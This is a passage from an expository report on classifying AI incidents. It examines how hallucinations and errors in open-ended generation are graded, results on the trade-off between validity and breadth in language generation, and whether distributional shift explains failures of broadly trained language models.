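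Researchers also disagree about the underlying cause of hallucination. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) contrasts the statistical view, on which better training goals could mitigate the problem, with its own view that hallucination follows from the transformer architecture. The bound counts against architecture as the only cause, because it applies to any model that fits its training distribution, but it doesn't rule out that the architecture adds errors of its own. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats classification as one of several theoretical perspectives, alongside work on what computers can compute and on how much a model loses when it compresses its training data. A coder who records "misclassification" as the cause of an incident is choosing among these theories, and a news report almost never contains the evidence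 needed to do that.

Researchers also disagree about the scope of the word "error." *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) criticizes a proof by Xu and colleagues for treating arbitrary errors as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues avoid this criticism by stating that hallucinations are only one kind of error. But their inequality does not distinguish between kinds of error, and a category based on it would not either.

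*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) raises the most useful challenge for incident coding. It argues that researchers apply "hallucination" to very different failures, often without defining it, and proposes sorting confident wrong answers into two kinds by rewording the question. An error is a "semantic illusion" if some rewording brings out the correct answer, which means the model had the knowledge but did not use it, and a "confabulation" if no rewording does. The singleton result explains confabulations well, since rewording a question cannot supply a birthday the model doesn't know. It does not explain semantic illusions, although the general bound counts both kinds of error in the same way.

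Outsiders can apply this distinction because rewording a question requires only access to the model, and the proposed labels become stable after about ten paraphrases. By contrast, showing that a falsehood came from a singleton would require counting facts in the training data, which developers seldom publish. Lucky guesses complicate the test when a question has few possible answers. Ten random guesses at a birthday would include the right date less than 3% of the time, but ten random answers to a yes-or-no question would almost certainly include the right one.

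## Errors when there is no single correct answer

A birthday has one right value, but most requests to a chatbot don't. Suppose a café owner asks for a short summary, in plain English, of a lease she is about to sign. The lease runs for a year at £2,000 a month and renews for a second year unless she gives three months' notice. Here are three invented summaries:

- *Incomplete.* Everything it states is true, but it leaves out the renewal.
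- *False clause.* It covers every term, but it gives the notice period as one month.
- *Legalistic.* It is accurate and complete, but it repeats the lease's legal wording, which she cannot follow.

A strict marker fails all three summaries, so the developer sees the same mark for problems that need different fixes. To fix the incomplete summary, the developer needs a list of terms that every summary must cover. The false clause needs a check of each statement against the lease, and the legalistic summary needs some way to find out who the reader is. A lenient marker who looks only for false statements passes the incomplete and legalistic summaries.

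The summaries can't be told apart by their potential harm either, since with any of them the owner might miss the deadline and owe £24,000 for a second year. If the error had been a misspelling of the landlord's middle name instead of a false clause, it would have cost her nothing. Her solicitor would be happy with the legalistic version. A single mark doesn't distinguish what is wrong with the text from how much it matters and to whom.

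### What can stand in for the correct label

A tester could ask a solicitor to write a reference summary, then score other summaries by how closely they resemble it. Older automatic measures do this by counting shared words and phrases. The summary with the false clause would score very well, because it might differ from the solicitor's version by one word, while a good summary in fresh wording would score badly. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, tested three word-overlap measures on short exam answers. Given two answers of different quality, the measures scored the better one higher 52% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

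A valid set is fairer to paraphrases because it includes every acceptable summary. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly considers all the answers compatible with a prompt's facts and premises, and defines the prompt as underdetermined if there is more than one. "Should I sign this lease?" is underdetermined when the prompt doesn't mention what the owner can afford. The paper conjectures that no answer to such a prompt can be strongly correct, strictly unbiased and decisive at the same time. A firm "yes" has to rely on a preference that the facts don't supply. However, a valid set only separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, so it cannot by itself distinguish the three bad summaries from one another.

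A rubric has separate scores for dimensions such as accuracy, coverage and suitability for the reader. Someone has to choose those dimensions, and averaging the scores can hide a serious failure in one of them.

The last option is to ask the reader, whose judgement is good evidence of suitability but poor evidence of accuracy. Only the café owner knows whether she understood the summary, but she cannot spot the false notice period without reading the lease, which she was trying to avoid.

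### How translators grade errors

Translators faced this problem long before chatbots. The QTLaunchpad project produced Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking translation errors by hand, and one version of its definition dates from 2015. Annotators highlight each error in the translation and give it a category and a severity. The survey *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) lists seven broad categories: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions, audience appropriateness, and design and markup. *adaptMLLM* (2024) describes a core set in which the subcategories of accuracy include addition (information that the source lacks), omission (content missing from the translation), and mistranslation (misrepresenting the source).

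The lease summaries fit this scheme well. The incomplete summary has an omission, the false clause is in effect a mistranslation, and the legalistic summary fails on audience appropriateness. Facebook's Burmese and Thai errors would both count as mistranslations.

Annotators can't highlight missing text, so *Error Span Annotation* (2024) has them mark omissions on a placeholder word. Its instructions define an error as minor if the wording could be better or more natural, and as major if it seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read or less usable.

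An error's severity is harder to define in advance than its category. Annotators in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation, used three levels: major, minor, and neutral for purely subjective opinions. Many MQM schemes also have a critical level, but the researchers dropped it because its definition often depends on context. For example, a renewal clause missing from the lease is critical for an owner who plans to leave after a year but fairly harmless for one who plans to stay for ten.

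Evaluators usually add the errors up. In the version that *XToM* (2025) sets out, the score is

$$\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,s_j\,w_i}{\text{number of words}}\right)\times \text{maximum score}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of errors of type $i$ and severity $j$, $s_j$ the multiplier for that severity, and $w_i$ the weight of that type. Suppose each lease summary is 200 words long and has one major error, with a penalty of 5. All three then score 97.5 out of 100. The total loses the same information as the single mark did, and it makes a summary that could cost £24,000 look nearly perfect. The useful part of MQM is the list of errors behind the score.

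MQM has two limits as a model for incident coding. It compares a text with a source, and there is no source when a chatbot is asked to name a café. Its categories also describe the text, so labeling the error in the "good morning" post a "mistranslation" would not identify what caused it.

### Measuring severity in language models

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tried to grade factual errors by severity. Wang put 10,000 queries in eight subject areas to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps, and a tiebreaker settled large disagreements. A wrong middle name scores 1, a wrong year for a major event scores 2, an answer whose central claim is wrong scores 3, and an invented court case scores 4.

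To summarize each model, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

$$\log_{10} N(m)=a-b\,m$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of errors with severity $m$ or higher. If $b$ is 1, $N(m)$ falls tenfold with each extra point of severity. A smaller $b$ means severe errors make up a larger share of the total. Wang's main claim is that models with the same error rate can differ greatly in $b$. Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other and values of $b$ whose confidence intervals did not overlap. Wang gives a higher count, 85, for scores based on human consensus, but the human study the paper describes in detail covers only 519 answers from 15 models, so 31 is the safer figure.

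The paper's leading example, a comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, does not hold up well. Both models erred on about 59% of queries, and their slopes, $b$ = 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral, suggest that DeepSeek's errors were much more often severe. But in Wang's counts, scaled to a million queries, DeepSeek made 4,261 errors of severity 3 or higher and Ministral made 4,260. At severity 2.5 or higher, Ministral made more, 18,291 against 11,028. The slopes are misleading because Wang's procedure chose a different starting severity for each model. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope starts at 0.5 and Ministral's at 2.5, so they cover different ranges of severity.

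The plain counts support the underlying idea better than the slopes do. Qwen3-Next-80B and Mistral-Medium-3 also both erred on about 59% of queries, but the judges gave 5.6% of Qwen's answers a severity of 2 or higher, against 16.1% of Mistral's. In a manual check, about a third of the judges' scores of exactly 2 were too high, ranging from 15% to 55% by model. These inflated scores could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

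Two further results raise concerns about adding a severity scale to an incident taxonomy. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of models by $b$ barely correlated with the old one (rank correlation 0.16). A coder working from a news report could hardly tell nine levels apart. Wang also concluded that severe errors differ in kind from mild ones, because fabrications made up 39% of high-severity errors and none of the mildest. Part of this result follows from the scale's definition, which reserves the top two levels for fabrication. A taxonomy that needs both severity and kind of error should record them in separate fields.

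### Eight classes of answer

Yotkova and colleagues took a different approach and sorted answers by how they relate to the question and a reference answer. Their taxonomy has eight classes, in order from best to worst. They built a dataset, CAP-Correctness, of 8,827 examples from three sets of multiple-choice exam questions, with the options removed. A language model wrote one answer to order for each example, such as a partial answer or a correct answer with a false addition. To see how real answers were distributed, they also put 1,000 of the questions to three older models, and human annotators classified the results:

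| Class | Meaning | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the reference | 111 | 84 | 48 |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | 268 | 232 | 296 |
| Alternative-correct | A different correct answer | 235 | 102 | 242 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Correct, with true additions | 213 | 114 | 225 |
| Partial | Only part of the required information | 37 | 251 | 73 |
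| Overinclusive-invalid | Correct, with false additions | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| Invalid | Wrong | 123 | 206 | 91 |
| Contradictory | Contradicts the reference or the question's premise | 6 | 3 | 8 |

A single mark can hide much of this detail. If a marker accepts the first four classes but not partial answers, GPT-4o gets 83%, Qwen 81% and Gemini 53%. If the marker also accepts partial answers, Qwen gets 88%, GPT-4o 86% and Gemini 78%. Most of Gemini's large deficit under the stricter rule therefore came from incomplete answers. The order of GPT-4o and Qwen depends on the rule, although the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance.

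Comparing answers with a reference can penalize correct ones. Nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were right but different from the reference (the alternative-correct row). Yotkova and colleagues also designed an automatic score, CAP, which checks whether the candidate answer and the reference each follow logically from the other. In their example, "Jupiter" and "Mars" both answer a question correctly, but neither follows from the other, so the score is low. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o's alternative-correct answers averaged 32, much nearer to its invalid answers (26) than to its equivalent ones (79).

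The classes only partly fit the lease example. The incomplete summary clearly belongs in the "partial" class. The nearest class for the false clause is "overinclusive-invalid", although the wrong notice period replaces a term rather than adding one. The legalistic summary would be labeled "equivalent", because no class covers whether a summary suits its reader. Each answer also gets only one label, so if a summary were both incomplete and false, the label would record only one of those errors.

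The order of the classes is also a choice. Yotkova and colleagues rank a partial answer above one with false additions, but a tenant would rather read a wrong street name than miss the renewal because the answer left it out. They acknowledge that some applications may need neighbouring classes in a different order, and write that "there is no taxonomy-free notion of how correct an open-ended answer is".

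### How far judges agree

There is little evidence on whether different people apply these scales the same way. Wang's three expert raters each scored the same 519 answers without knowing which model had written them. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when their scores have little in common, was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of three. One person's severity score is therefore only moderately reliable, and averaging improves reliability considerably.

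The language models that scored the full dataset agreed much less, with 0.37 for one judge and 0.55 for the average of two. In a pilot with 100 answers, they flagged every answer that a human rated at severity 2.5 or higher, but the human agreed with only 18% of their flags. Some of their clearest mistakes were about which answers count as valid. They marked down "emperor" where the reference had "king", though the ruler used both titles, and they penalized correct figures with different rounding and correct answers that included caveats.

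Agreement is higher for the eight classes, but it is measured differently. Yotkova and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on 1,638 examples, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This compares one person's label with the class the language model was meant to produce. Each example had only one annotator, so the figure doesn't show how often two people would agree. Answers written to fit a class are also probably easier to sort than ordinary ones.

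Raters can disagree without either being wrong. The café owner and her solicitor, for example, would give the legalistic summary very different marks, and averaging them would produce a middling score that fits neither reader. Adding raters reduces noise when they are judging accuracy, but when they are judging suitability, it is better to record who each reader was.

### Errors that no single output contains

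So far each error has been in one output. Now suppose thousands of people ask a chatbot to name their café, and it suggests "The Daily Grind" to all of them. It's a good name, so every output is in the valid set and the per-prompt failure rate is zero. The system has still failed its users, but only someone who compares many outputs will notice. Engineers call this loss of variety mode collapse. It is hard to report as an incident because there may be no single event to point to.

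In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied why avoiding errors and keeping variety might conflict. In their model, a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time. At each step, an algorithm must produce a string that the adversary hasn't shown yet, and it never learns whether the string was right. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings belong to the chosen language.

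They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list, one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for many such lists, no algorithm can reliably work out which language the adversary chose. Producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language, but the algorithm may have to give up breadth, the range of valid strings it produces.

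In a toy example, the possible languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The adversary has chosen the even numbers and has revealed 48, 96 and 240 so far. The language could be the multiples of any divisor of 48. The number 144 is safe because it belongs to all of these languages. The number 50 is also valid, but a cautious algorithm avoids it because some of these languages exclude it. If the algorithm keeps to multiples of 48, it makes no errors but leaves out 23 of every 24 even numbers. In this easy case, the adversary must eventually reveal a number that widens the safe set. With harder lists of languages, the algorithm can never be sure which one is correct, and it may keep restricting itself to ever sparser parts of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early, overly broad guesses to hallucination and its later narrowness to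 mode collapse.

Later work asked whether this loss is unavoidable. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) concludes that the tension between consistency (producing only valid strings) and breadth is inherent under every formal notion of breadth in earlier work. Those notions were demanding. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, breadth meant covering every valid string absent from the training data. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) recount their earlier result that an algorithm can always reach a breadth of one half if breadth is instead the fraction of a ranked list of valid strings that it produces. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can claim about half of the strings first.

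That is a much smaller loss, but a generator might cover most of a language and still neglect one topic or style almost entirely. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage within every sufficiently large region of the language. By this measure, no guarantee above zero is possible for some lists. When strings vary along two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible for one candidate language may have to do worse for another, so its designer must choose which to favour. Anyone testing for lost variety must similarly choose which regions to examine, since a test can find gaps only in those regions.

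### Errors that never stop

All these results require the errors to stop eventually, which real chatbots' errors do not. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allowed them to continue forever at a limited rate $\beta$:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{|W_t|}{t}\le\beta$$

where $W_t$ is the set of steps up to time $t$ at which the algorithm's string was wrong.

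An algorithm's error rate can approach zero even if it never stops making errors. Their example is an infinite tree in which every node has two children. The top node holds one string, each node on the second level holds two, each on the third holds three, and so on. A language consists of all the strings along one path down the tree. Once the adversary reveals a string from a node, the algorithm knows that the node's other strings are valid too. It has to guess only when it runs out of them, because it can't tell which child comes next. The adversary can always choose a path that makes the guess wrong. After 100 levels the algorithm has made 100 errors in 5,050 steps, about 2%. After 1,000 levels it has made 1,000 errors in 500,500 steps, about 0.2%. The rate keeps falling towards zero, but no algorithm can make the errors end.

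Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that for every error rate above zero, some collection of languages allows that rate and no lower one. They constructed other collections where the algorithm can reach a certain breadth but cannot exceed it at any error rate, so tolerating more mistakes beyond that point adds no variety. These collections are all uncountable, too large to number in a list, so the earlier guarantees for countable collections still hold. The proofs show what can happen in principle, but not how a particular chatbot trades errors against variety.

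They distinguish the share of steps at which a system errs from the share of its distinct outputs that are wrong. In real systems, the two can be very different. A system might repeat one correct answer at 99 of every 100 steps and invent a new falsehood at the hundredth. After 10,000 steps its error rate would be 1%, but 100 of its 101 distinct outputs would be false. An investigator who removed duplicates before counting would report that 99% of its outputs were wrong. In part of their work, Panigrahi and colleagues made the two shares equal by forbidding repeats, which users of a chatbot can't do.

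### Tasks that still have clear answers

Many tasks for language models still have clear answers. A multiple-choice question has one right letter, a sum has one right value, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. A developer might therefore argue that much of this trouble is avoidable.

This is largely true. Multiple-choice questions and sums have one valid answer, so the classifier's error model works almost unchanged, apart from the randomness of sampling. Endlessly many programs can solve the same problem, but testers can still mark them mechanically by running tests, without listing the alternatives, provided that the tests cover what matters. So the main difficulty with open-ended generation is the lack of a procedure for deciding what is acceptable, more than the number of acceptable outputs. For the lease summary, a simple check could compare the notice period with the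 lease and confirm that the summary mentions the renewal, but a person still has to judge whether the owner can follow it.

A question can also have a single correct answer only because of the test's format. The questions in CAP-Correctness came from multiple-choice exams, where each had one right option. When the options were removed, annotators found hundreds of correct answers that were not in the reference. Chatbot users rarely supply a list of options, so answers to their questions are harder to mark than answers to a multiple-choice test.

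Even when a question has a single correct answer, a wrong response does not show why the system failed. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system may reason correctly on a reasoning test and still be marked wrong because of bad formatting, a calculation slip or a fault in the dataset.

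## Whether distributional shift explains failures of broadly trained models

A wrong answer counts as a misclassification whatever caused it, while attributing it to distributional shift is a claim about the cause. If a classifier has one training set, an engineer can check that claim by comparing the set with the data in use. A chatbot has learned from a large part of the public web and then from several further rounds of training, so it is much less clear what to compare its prompts with.

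### Three types of shift

Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of meeting input $x$ with correct label $y$. A shift has occurred when $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq p_{\text{use}}(x,y)$. This probability can be split in two ways,

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

and the three standard types of shift differ in which factor changes:

| Type | Changes | Stays the same | Classifier example |
|---|---|---|---|
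| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | A dog detector that learned from dogs on grass meets a dog in a raincoat. It is still a dog. |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | A yellow-light detector moves from test images, 10% of which show a yellow light, to a motorway where 0.1% do. The lights look the same. |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | Possibly nothing | A forum's filter learned to allow adverts for cryptocurrency, and the forum then bans them. |

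The dog example comes from the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025). "Out-of-distribution" is the usual term for data that a shift has affected.

Each type of shift calls for a different repair. A developer would collect more pictures for the dog detector, raise the yellow-light detector's threshold, and relabel the forum's old adverts. Collecting more adverts with the old labels would only reinforce the abandoned rule. But each repair works only if the part that is supposed to stay the same does so. If motorway lights also look different, a new threshold won't be enough. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) says the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking whether its stable part is believable.

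For classifiers with two labels, a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao presents, limits how much harm a shift can do:

$$\epsilon_{\text{use}}(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+\tfrac12 d+\lambda^*$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h)$ and $\epsilon_{\text{use}}(h)$ are the error rates of classifier $h$ on the two distributions. $d$ measures how far the inputs differ, as far as classifiers of this kind can detect, and $\lambda^*$ is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier of this kind can reach. If a classifier errs on 3% of the training distribution, $d$ is 16% and $\lambda^*$ is 2%, its error rate in use can't exceed 13%. Concept shift raises $\lambda^*$, because no single filter can suit both the forum's old rule and its new one. If $d$ and $\lambda^*$ are both close to zero, shift can't account for many errors, and the engineer has to look for another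 cause.

### Which training distribution

A language model learns in stages. For pretraining, Zhao writes the distribution as a mixture of sources,

$$P_{\text{pre}}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\alpha_j P_j$$

where each $P_j$ might be news, forum posts or computer code, and $\alpha_j$ is its share. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations with good replies. They usually go on to train it on people's preferences between replies. Finally, the prompt steers the model without changing it. A prompt can include worked examples, which Zhao compares to a tiny dataset from the task at hand.

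Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on which stage it is compared with. In the case of the café owner who asked for a summary of her lease, the document is ordinary relative to the pretraining data, because the web contains plenty of leases. The fine-tuning conversations, however, may not include a single request to summarize one, and the prompt contains the lease itself. If the summary gives the wrong notice period, an investigator could truthfully call the material familiar, unfamiliar or directly supplied.

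Pretraining data make a poor reference for two reasons. First, Zhao notes that the mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to state which uses it covers. Second, web pages seldom consist of an instruction followed by a helpful reply. Almost every chatbot conversation is therefore out of distribution relative to web text, including the ones that go well, so this difference can't explain why a particular conversation fails.

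A model can also fail without a distributional shift. The birthday result of Kalai and colleagues, for example, describes errors on questions from the same source as the training data. Rare inputs are easy to mistake for shifted ones. If a low yellow moon appears in one training image in 100,000 and in one frame in 100,000 on the road, the distributions match and the light detector has failed on a rare case. Showing a shift would also require evidence that such moons are more common in use than in the training data.

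### What counts as the label

During pretraining, the label is the next token of a recorded text, and the three formulas apply unchanged. They apply less well when the label is a whole reply. Estimating label shift requires knowing roughly how often each label is correct before and after the change, but a particular 100-word reply will probably never be needed twice. Label shift can therefore be estimated only for broad features of the output, such as the language it should be in.

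Concept shift translates better to open-ended generation. The set of valid answers to a prompt can change after training, just as the correct label can in classification, so that $V_{\text{train}}(x)\neq V_{\text{use}}(x)$. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, gives an example. A model whose training ended before 2023 may answer "Which team does Messi play for?" with Paris Saint-Germain, which was once correct, but the footballer has since moved to Inter Miami.

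Cases like this best justify keeping the category, because the diagnosis points to repairs that the label "misclassification" would not suggest. Yang and colleagues describe putting current documents in the prompt, fine-tuning on new facts, and editing the stored fact inside the model. They explain that after a successful edit, the model should give the new answer both to the original question and to "Which team is Messi in?", while its answer about LeBron James's team should stay the same.

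Some older remedies for distributional shift have worked poorly on language models, however. Yang and colleagues found that label smoothing, a training technique that discourages overconfidence, did not improve language models' performance on unfamiliar data. Simple data augmentation, such as swapping or deleting words in the training texts, made performance worse on most tasks. Worked examples in the prompt can help, but they introduce another shift if they differ from the case the model has to handle. Knowing that a shift caused a failure is therefore less useful for these models than it was for classifiers, unless it is also known what changed.

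### Measuring shift in real prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that shifts in prompts matter. The pretraining data is unknown, so Seegmiller and Preum kept the pretrained model fixed and varied only the fine-tuning data. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access.

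They divided the English prompts by time, by user group (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and by location. In each of 192 settings, they compared two copies of the same model. One copy learned from prompts and replies from a different period, group or location than the test prompts, for instance from Tokyo when the test prompts came from California. The other, which they call the oracle, learned from other prompts and replies from the same period, group or location as the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which copy answered 100 test prompts better.

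To measure the shift itself, they used MAUVE, a score that compares two collections of texts and runs from 0 (very different) to 1 (alike). Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other. Averaged over three models, the results were:

| Training and test prompts differ in | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
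| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize this as a 73% average loss, meaning that GPT-4o preferred the oracle's answer in 73% of comparisons on average. The figure doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, and because both answers may have been acceptable, or both bad, it doesn't show how often a shift produces the kind of failure that people report as an incident.

The size of a shift also predicts how often models lose less well than expected. Prompts from other user groups resembled the training prompts more than later prompts did, yet the models lost about twice as often on them. This is partly because, in the tests over time, the oracle's data ran from the start of the collection up to the test period, so both copies learned from many of the same months. The training sets for different groups or places had no such overlap. Within the tests over time, longer gaps brought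 larger shifts and more losses.

Data quality is a less plausible explanation for the results on groups and places, because each pair was tested in both directions, with Tokyo's model tested on California's prompts and California's model on Tokyo's. If one side simply had better training data, its model should have done better in both directions, but the oracle almost always did better.

It is less certain that this is covariate shift, as Seegmiller and Preum call it, because they measured the prompts but not the replies. WildChat's replies came from various OpenAI models, and if the mix of models differed between periods or groups, $p(y\mid x)$ changed as well. They kept only conversations classified as English, but one of their sample prompts from Paris is in French, so the difference between places may partly be a difference in language. Their models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters.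 Seegmiller and Preum expect the problem mainly in small models that serve a particular group of users, so the results are weak evidence about the largest chatbots.

### Unsettled terms and missing variables

Authors use these terms differently. Tamang and colleagues treat concept shift and "semantic shift" as the same thing and link it to new classes, as when a classifier that knows only cats and dogs sees a fox. For Zhao, semantic shift changes something incidental and leaves the underlying task unchanged. The fox could also count as label shift, since "fox" was never the right label before and now sometimes is. So two coders could use the same term for different events or label the same event differently.

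Seegmiller and Preum point out that out-of-distribution data is harder to define for text, partly because there is no settled model of how natural language is distributed, and that earlier researchers testing robustness mostly assumed a shift without measuring it. In their own measurements, MAUVE showed large shifts, but perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, stayed close to its value for random samples. They suggest that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that few prompts were hard to predict. If so, prompts that differed from the fine-tuning data still resembled the pretraining data.

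*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) points out that a shift can happen in something the text does not contain. Suppose a company's software labels customer messages as friendly or hostile, and "Thanks a lot." is a common message. In the training data, nine out of ten people who wrote it were pleased. After a product recall, only two out of ten are, and the rest are being sarcastic. If the message is as common as before, $p(x)$ has not changed, but the probability that the message is friendly has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2. This is concept shift if the input is only the text. If the input also includes the writer's mood, it is covariate shift, because the correct label for each mood has stayed the same and only the mix of moods has changed.

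The Messi question works the same way. If the date is part of the input, the right answer for each date never changed, and questions from 2024 are inputs that the training data did not cover. So the type of shift depends partly on which variables the investigator includes in the input.

Lin and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a variable can go missing. It may lie outside the text, like the writer's mood, or it may be in the text but disappear when a model converts the text into numbers. Standard corrections for shift give more weight to training examples that resemble the data in use, but they can only compare what the numbers capture. The resulting error has a limit:

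$$|L_{\text{est}}-L_{\text{use}}|\;\le\;\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

Here $L_{\text{use}}$ is the model's true average loss in use, and $L_{\text{est}}$ is the corrected estimate. Analysts can compute $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from data. $\sigma$ is how badly the numbers predict the loss, and $\nu$ is how uneven the weights are. The other three terms describe the missing variables. $C_Y$ is how much they would help to predict the loss, $C_D$ is how much they would help to tell the two distributions apart, and $\rho$ is how closely those two contributions go together. Analysts can't calculate these three terms without seeing the missing variables, so they have to assume plausible values or infer them later from measured performance.

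Lin and colleagues used GPT-4.1's results on competition problems to estimate how well it would solve altered versions. One set of alterations changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning a problem required. The standard correction overestimated performance on both sets, and more so when the reasoning had changed. Numerical representations from BERT and other older language models barely distinguished the problems with changed reasoning, which were harder, from the originals, whereas GPT-4.1's own representation did distinguish them. An investigator using an older model to look for a shift would therefore have found almost none, even though the problems required different reasoning.

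The size of the unseen part varies a lot. When the training and test sentences differed in how positive their writers meant to be, the best results came from assuming strong missing variables, with $\rho C_Y C_D$ around 0.8. For a hate-speech classifier moving from Reddit to Gab, another social media site, the best value was about 0.06, so either the text captured most of the difference or there was little difference to capture.

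### How far the term stretches

Zhao lists a very wide range of things that out-of-distribution shift can involve for a language model. The table takes six of them and adds what changed in each case and a repair that a developer might try.

| Item | What changed | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| New dialects | The inputs | Train on text in the dialect |
| New laws | The correct answers | Retrieve the current law |
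| New APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other) | The software that receives the output | Update the interface description |
| Long contexts | The length of the inputs | Train on longer inputs or split them |
| Changes in instruction-following | The model's behaviour | Compare with the earlier model |
| A different automated judge | The measure of success | Check the judge against people |

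New dialects and long contexts fit covariate shift, and a new law is a clear concept shift. The other items are harder to call distributional shift. A change in how well a model follows instructions may itself be the failure that needs explaining, and a new judge can lower a score even when the model and its users have not changed.

Zhao asks whether a good test score predicts good performance in use, and the broad heading makes sense for that question. Any difference between test and use can make the prediction wrong, so Zhao includes the prompts, their format and the scoring rule in the distribution. A coder who asks why one system failed on one occasion needs a narrower answer, because each of the six items in the table needs a different fix.

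The distribution of prompts also changes as people use a model. Zhao observes that users adapt their prompts in response to a model's outputs. In the WildChat samples that Seegmiller and Preum read by hand, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format. Some of the distributional shift may therefore be users' response to the chatbot.

### Testing the category on incidents

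Distributional shift explains an incident only if the investigator can name the reference distribution and check that the data in use differed from it in a way that affected the output. Both are possible for some systems that include language models. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines 150 incidents in systems that combine several components, such as a search index, a language model and outside tools. It attributes 11 of them (7.3%) to "query-document distribution shift", a mismatch between what users ask and the documents that the system searches. The operator has both the queries and the documents, so an engineer can measure how well they match.

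Neither collection in that comparison is the language model's training data, though. The investigator can apply the category here without considering what the model learned from, because the operator holds both collections. Distributional shift usually means a difference between training and use, so these 11 cases may not qualify.

A larger group of incidents, 10.7%, involved index drift, in which the search index goes out of date or stops matching the rest of the system. In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the index with a new embedding model, the component that turns text into numbers for searching, but nobody updated the model used for queries. The average similarity between queries and the documents retrieved fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system went on writing fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. The similarity scores had shifted, but recording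 the incident as "distributional shift" would hide the fact that the index and the queries were using different embedding models. Paul and Nandy also have a separate category for tools whose interfaces change (5.3%), which Zhao's list would group with new dialects.

Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented root cause, taking 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a small number of organizations, so their 7.3% is not an estimate for AI incidents in general. Two researchers coded every case and reached a kappa of 0.84 only after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so coders working alone would probably agree less. Failures caused by gaps in pretraining data are also likely to be missing from the sample, since few operators could have documented such a cause.

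An outsider who codes a chatbot incident from press reports seldom has the fine-tuning data, the developer's hidden instructions or any documents the system retrieved, so GMF's "Generalization Failure" is hard to confirm. Even a complete transcript is only one sample from the distribution in use, which isn't enough to tell how that distribution has changed.

Facts that change over time are an exception. If a developer has published the date at which a model's training data end, and the correct answer changed after that date, an outsider can make a good case for concept shift. The case would be stronger if the model's answer changed when the new fact was supplied in the prompt. Outsiders with access to the system can also compare versions of an input. For the "good morning" post in incident 72, they could have given Facebook's translator the same greeting in standard Arabic. A correct translation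 would have supported the guess that colloquial Arabic was the problem, but not the further guess that the training texts contained too little of it.

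## Where false positives and false negatives still apply

An error is a false positive if a system reported a condition that was absent. The system can be a language model, as long as someone has stated a condition that is either present or absent and someone can tell which. An investigator needs to know something about the training data to blame an error on distributional shift, but not to call it a false positive.

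The yellow-light detector whose results appear in the confusion matrix met both requirements, since anyone could check its answers against the picture. Three common uses of "false positive" and "false negative" with generative systems also meet them, although a different person decides in each case.

| System | Condition | Who decides whether it holds | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
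| Filter on a chatbot's messages | The message breaks a content policy | Whoever wrote the policy | Blocks an acceptable message | Lets a violation through |
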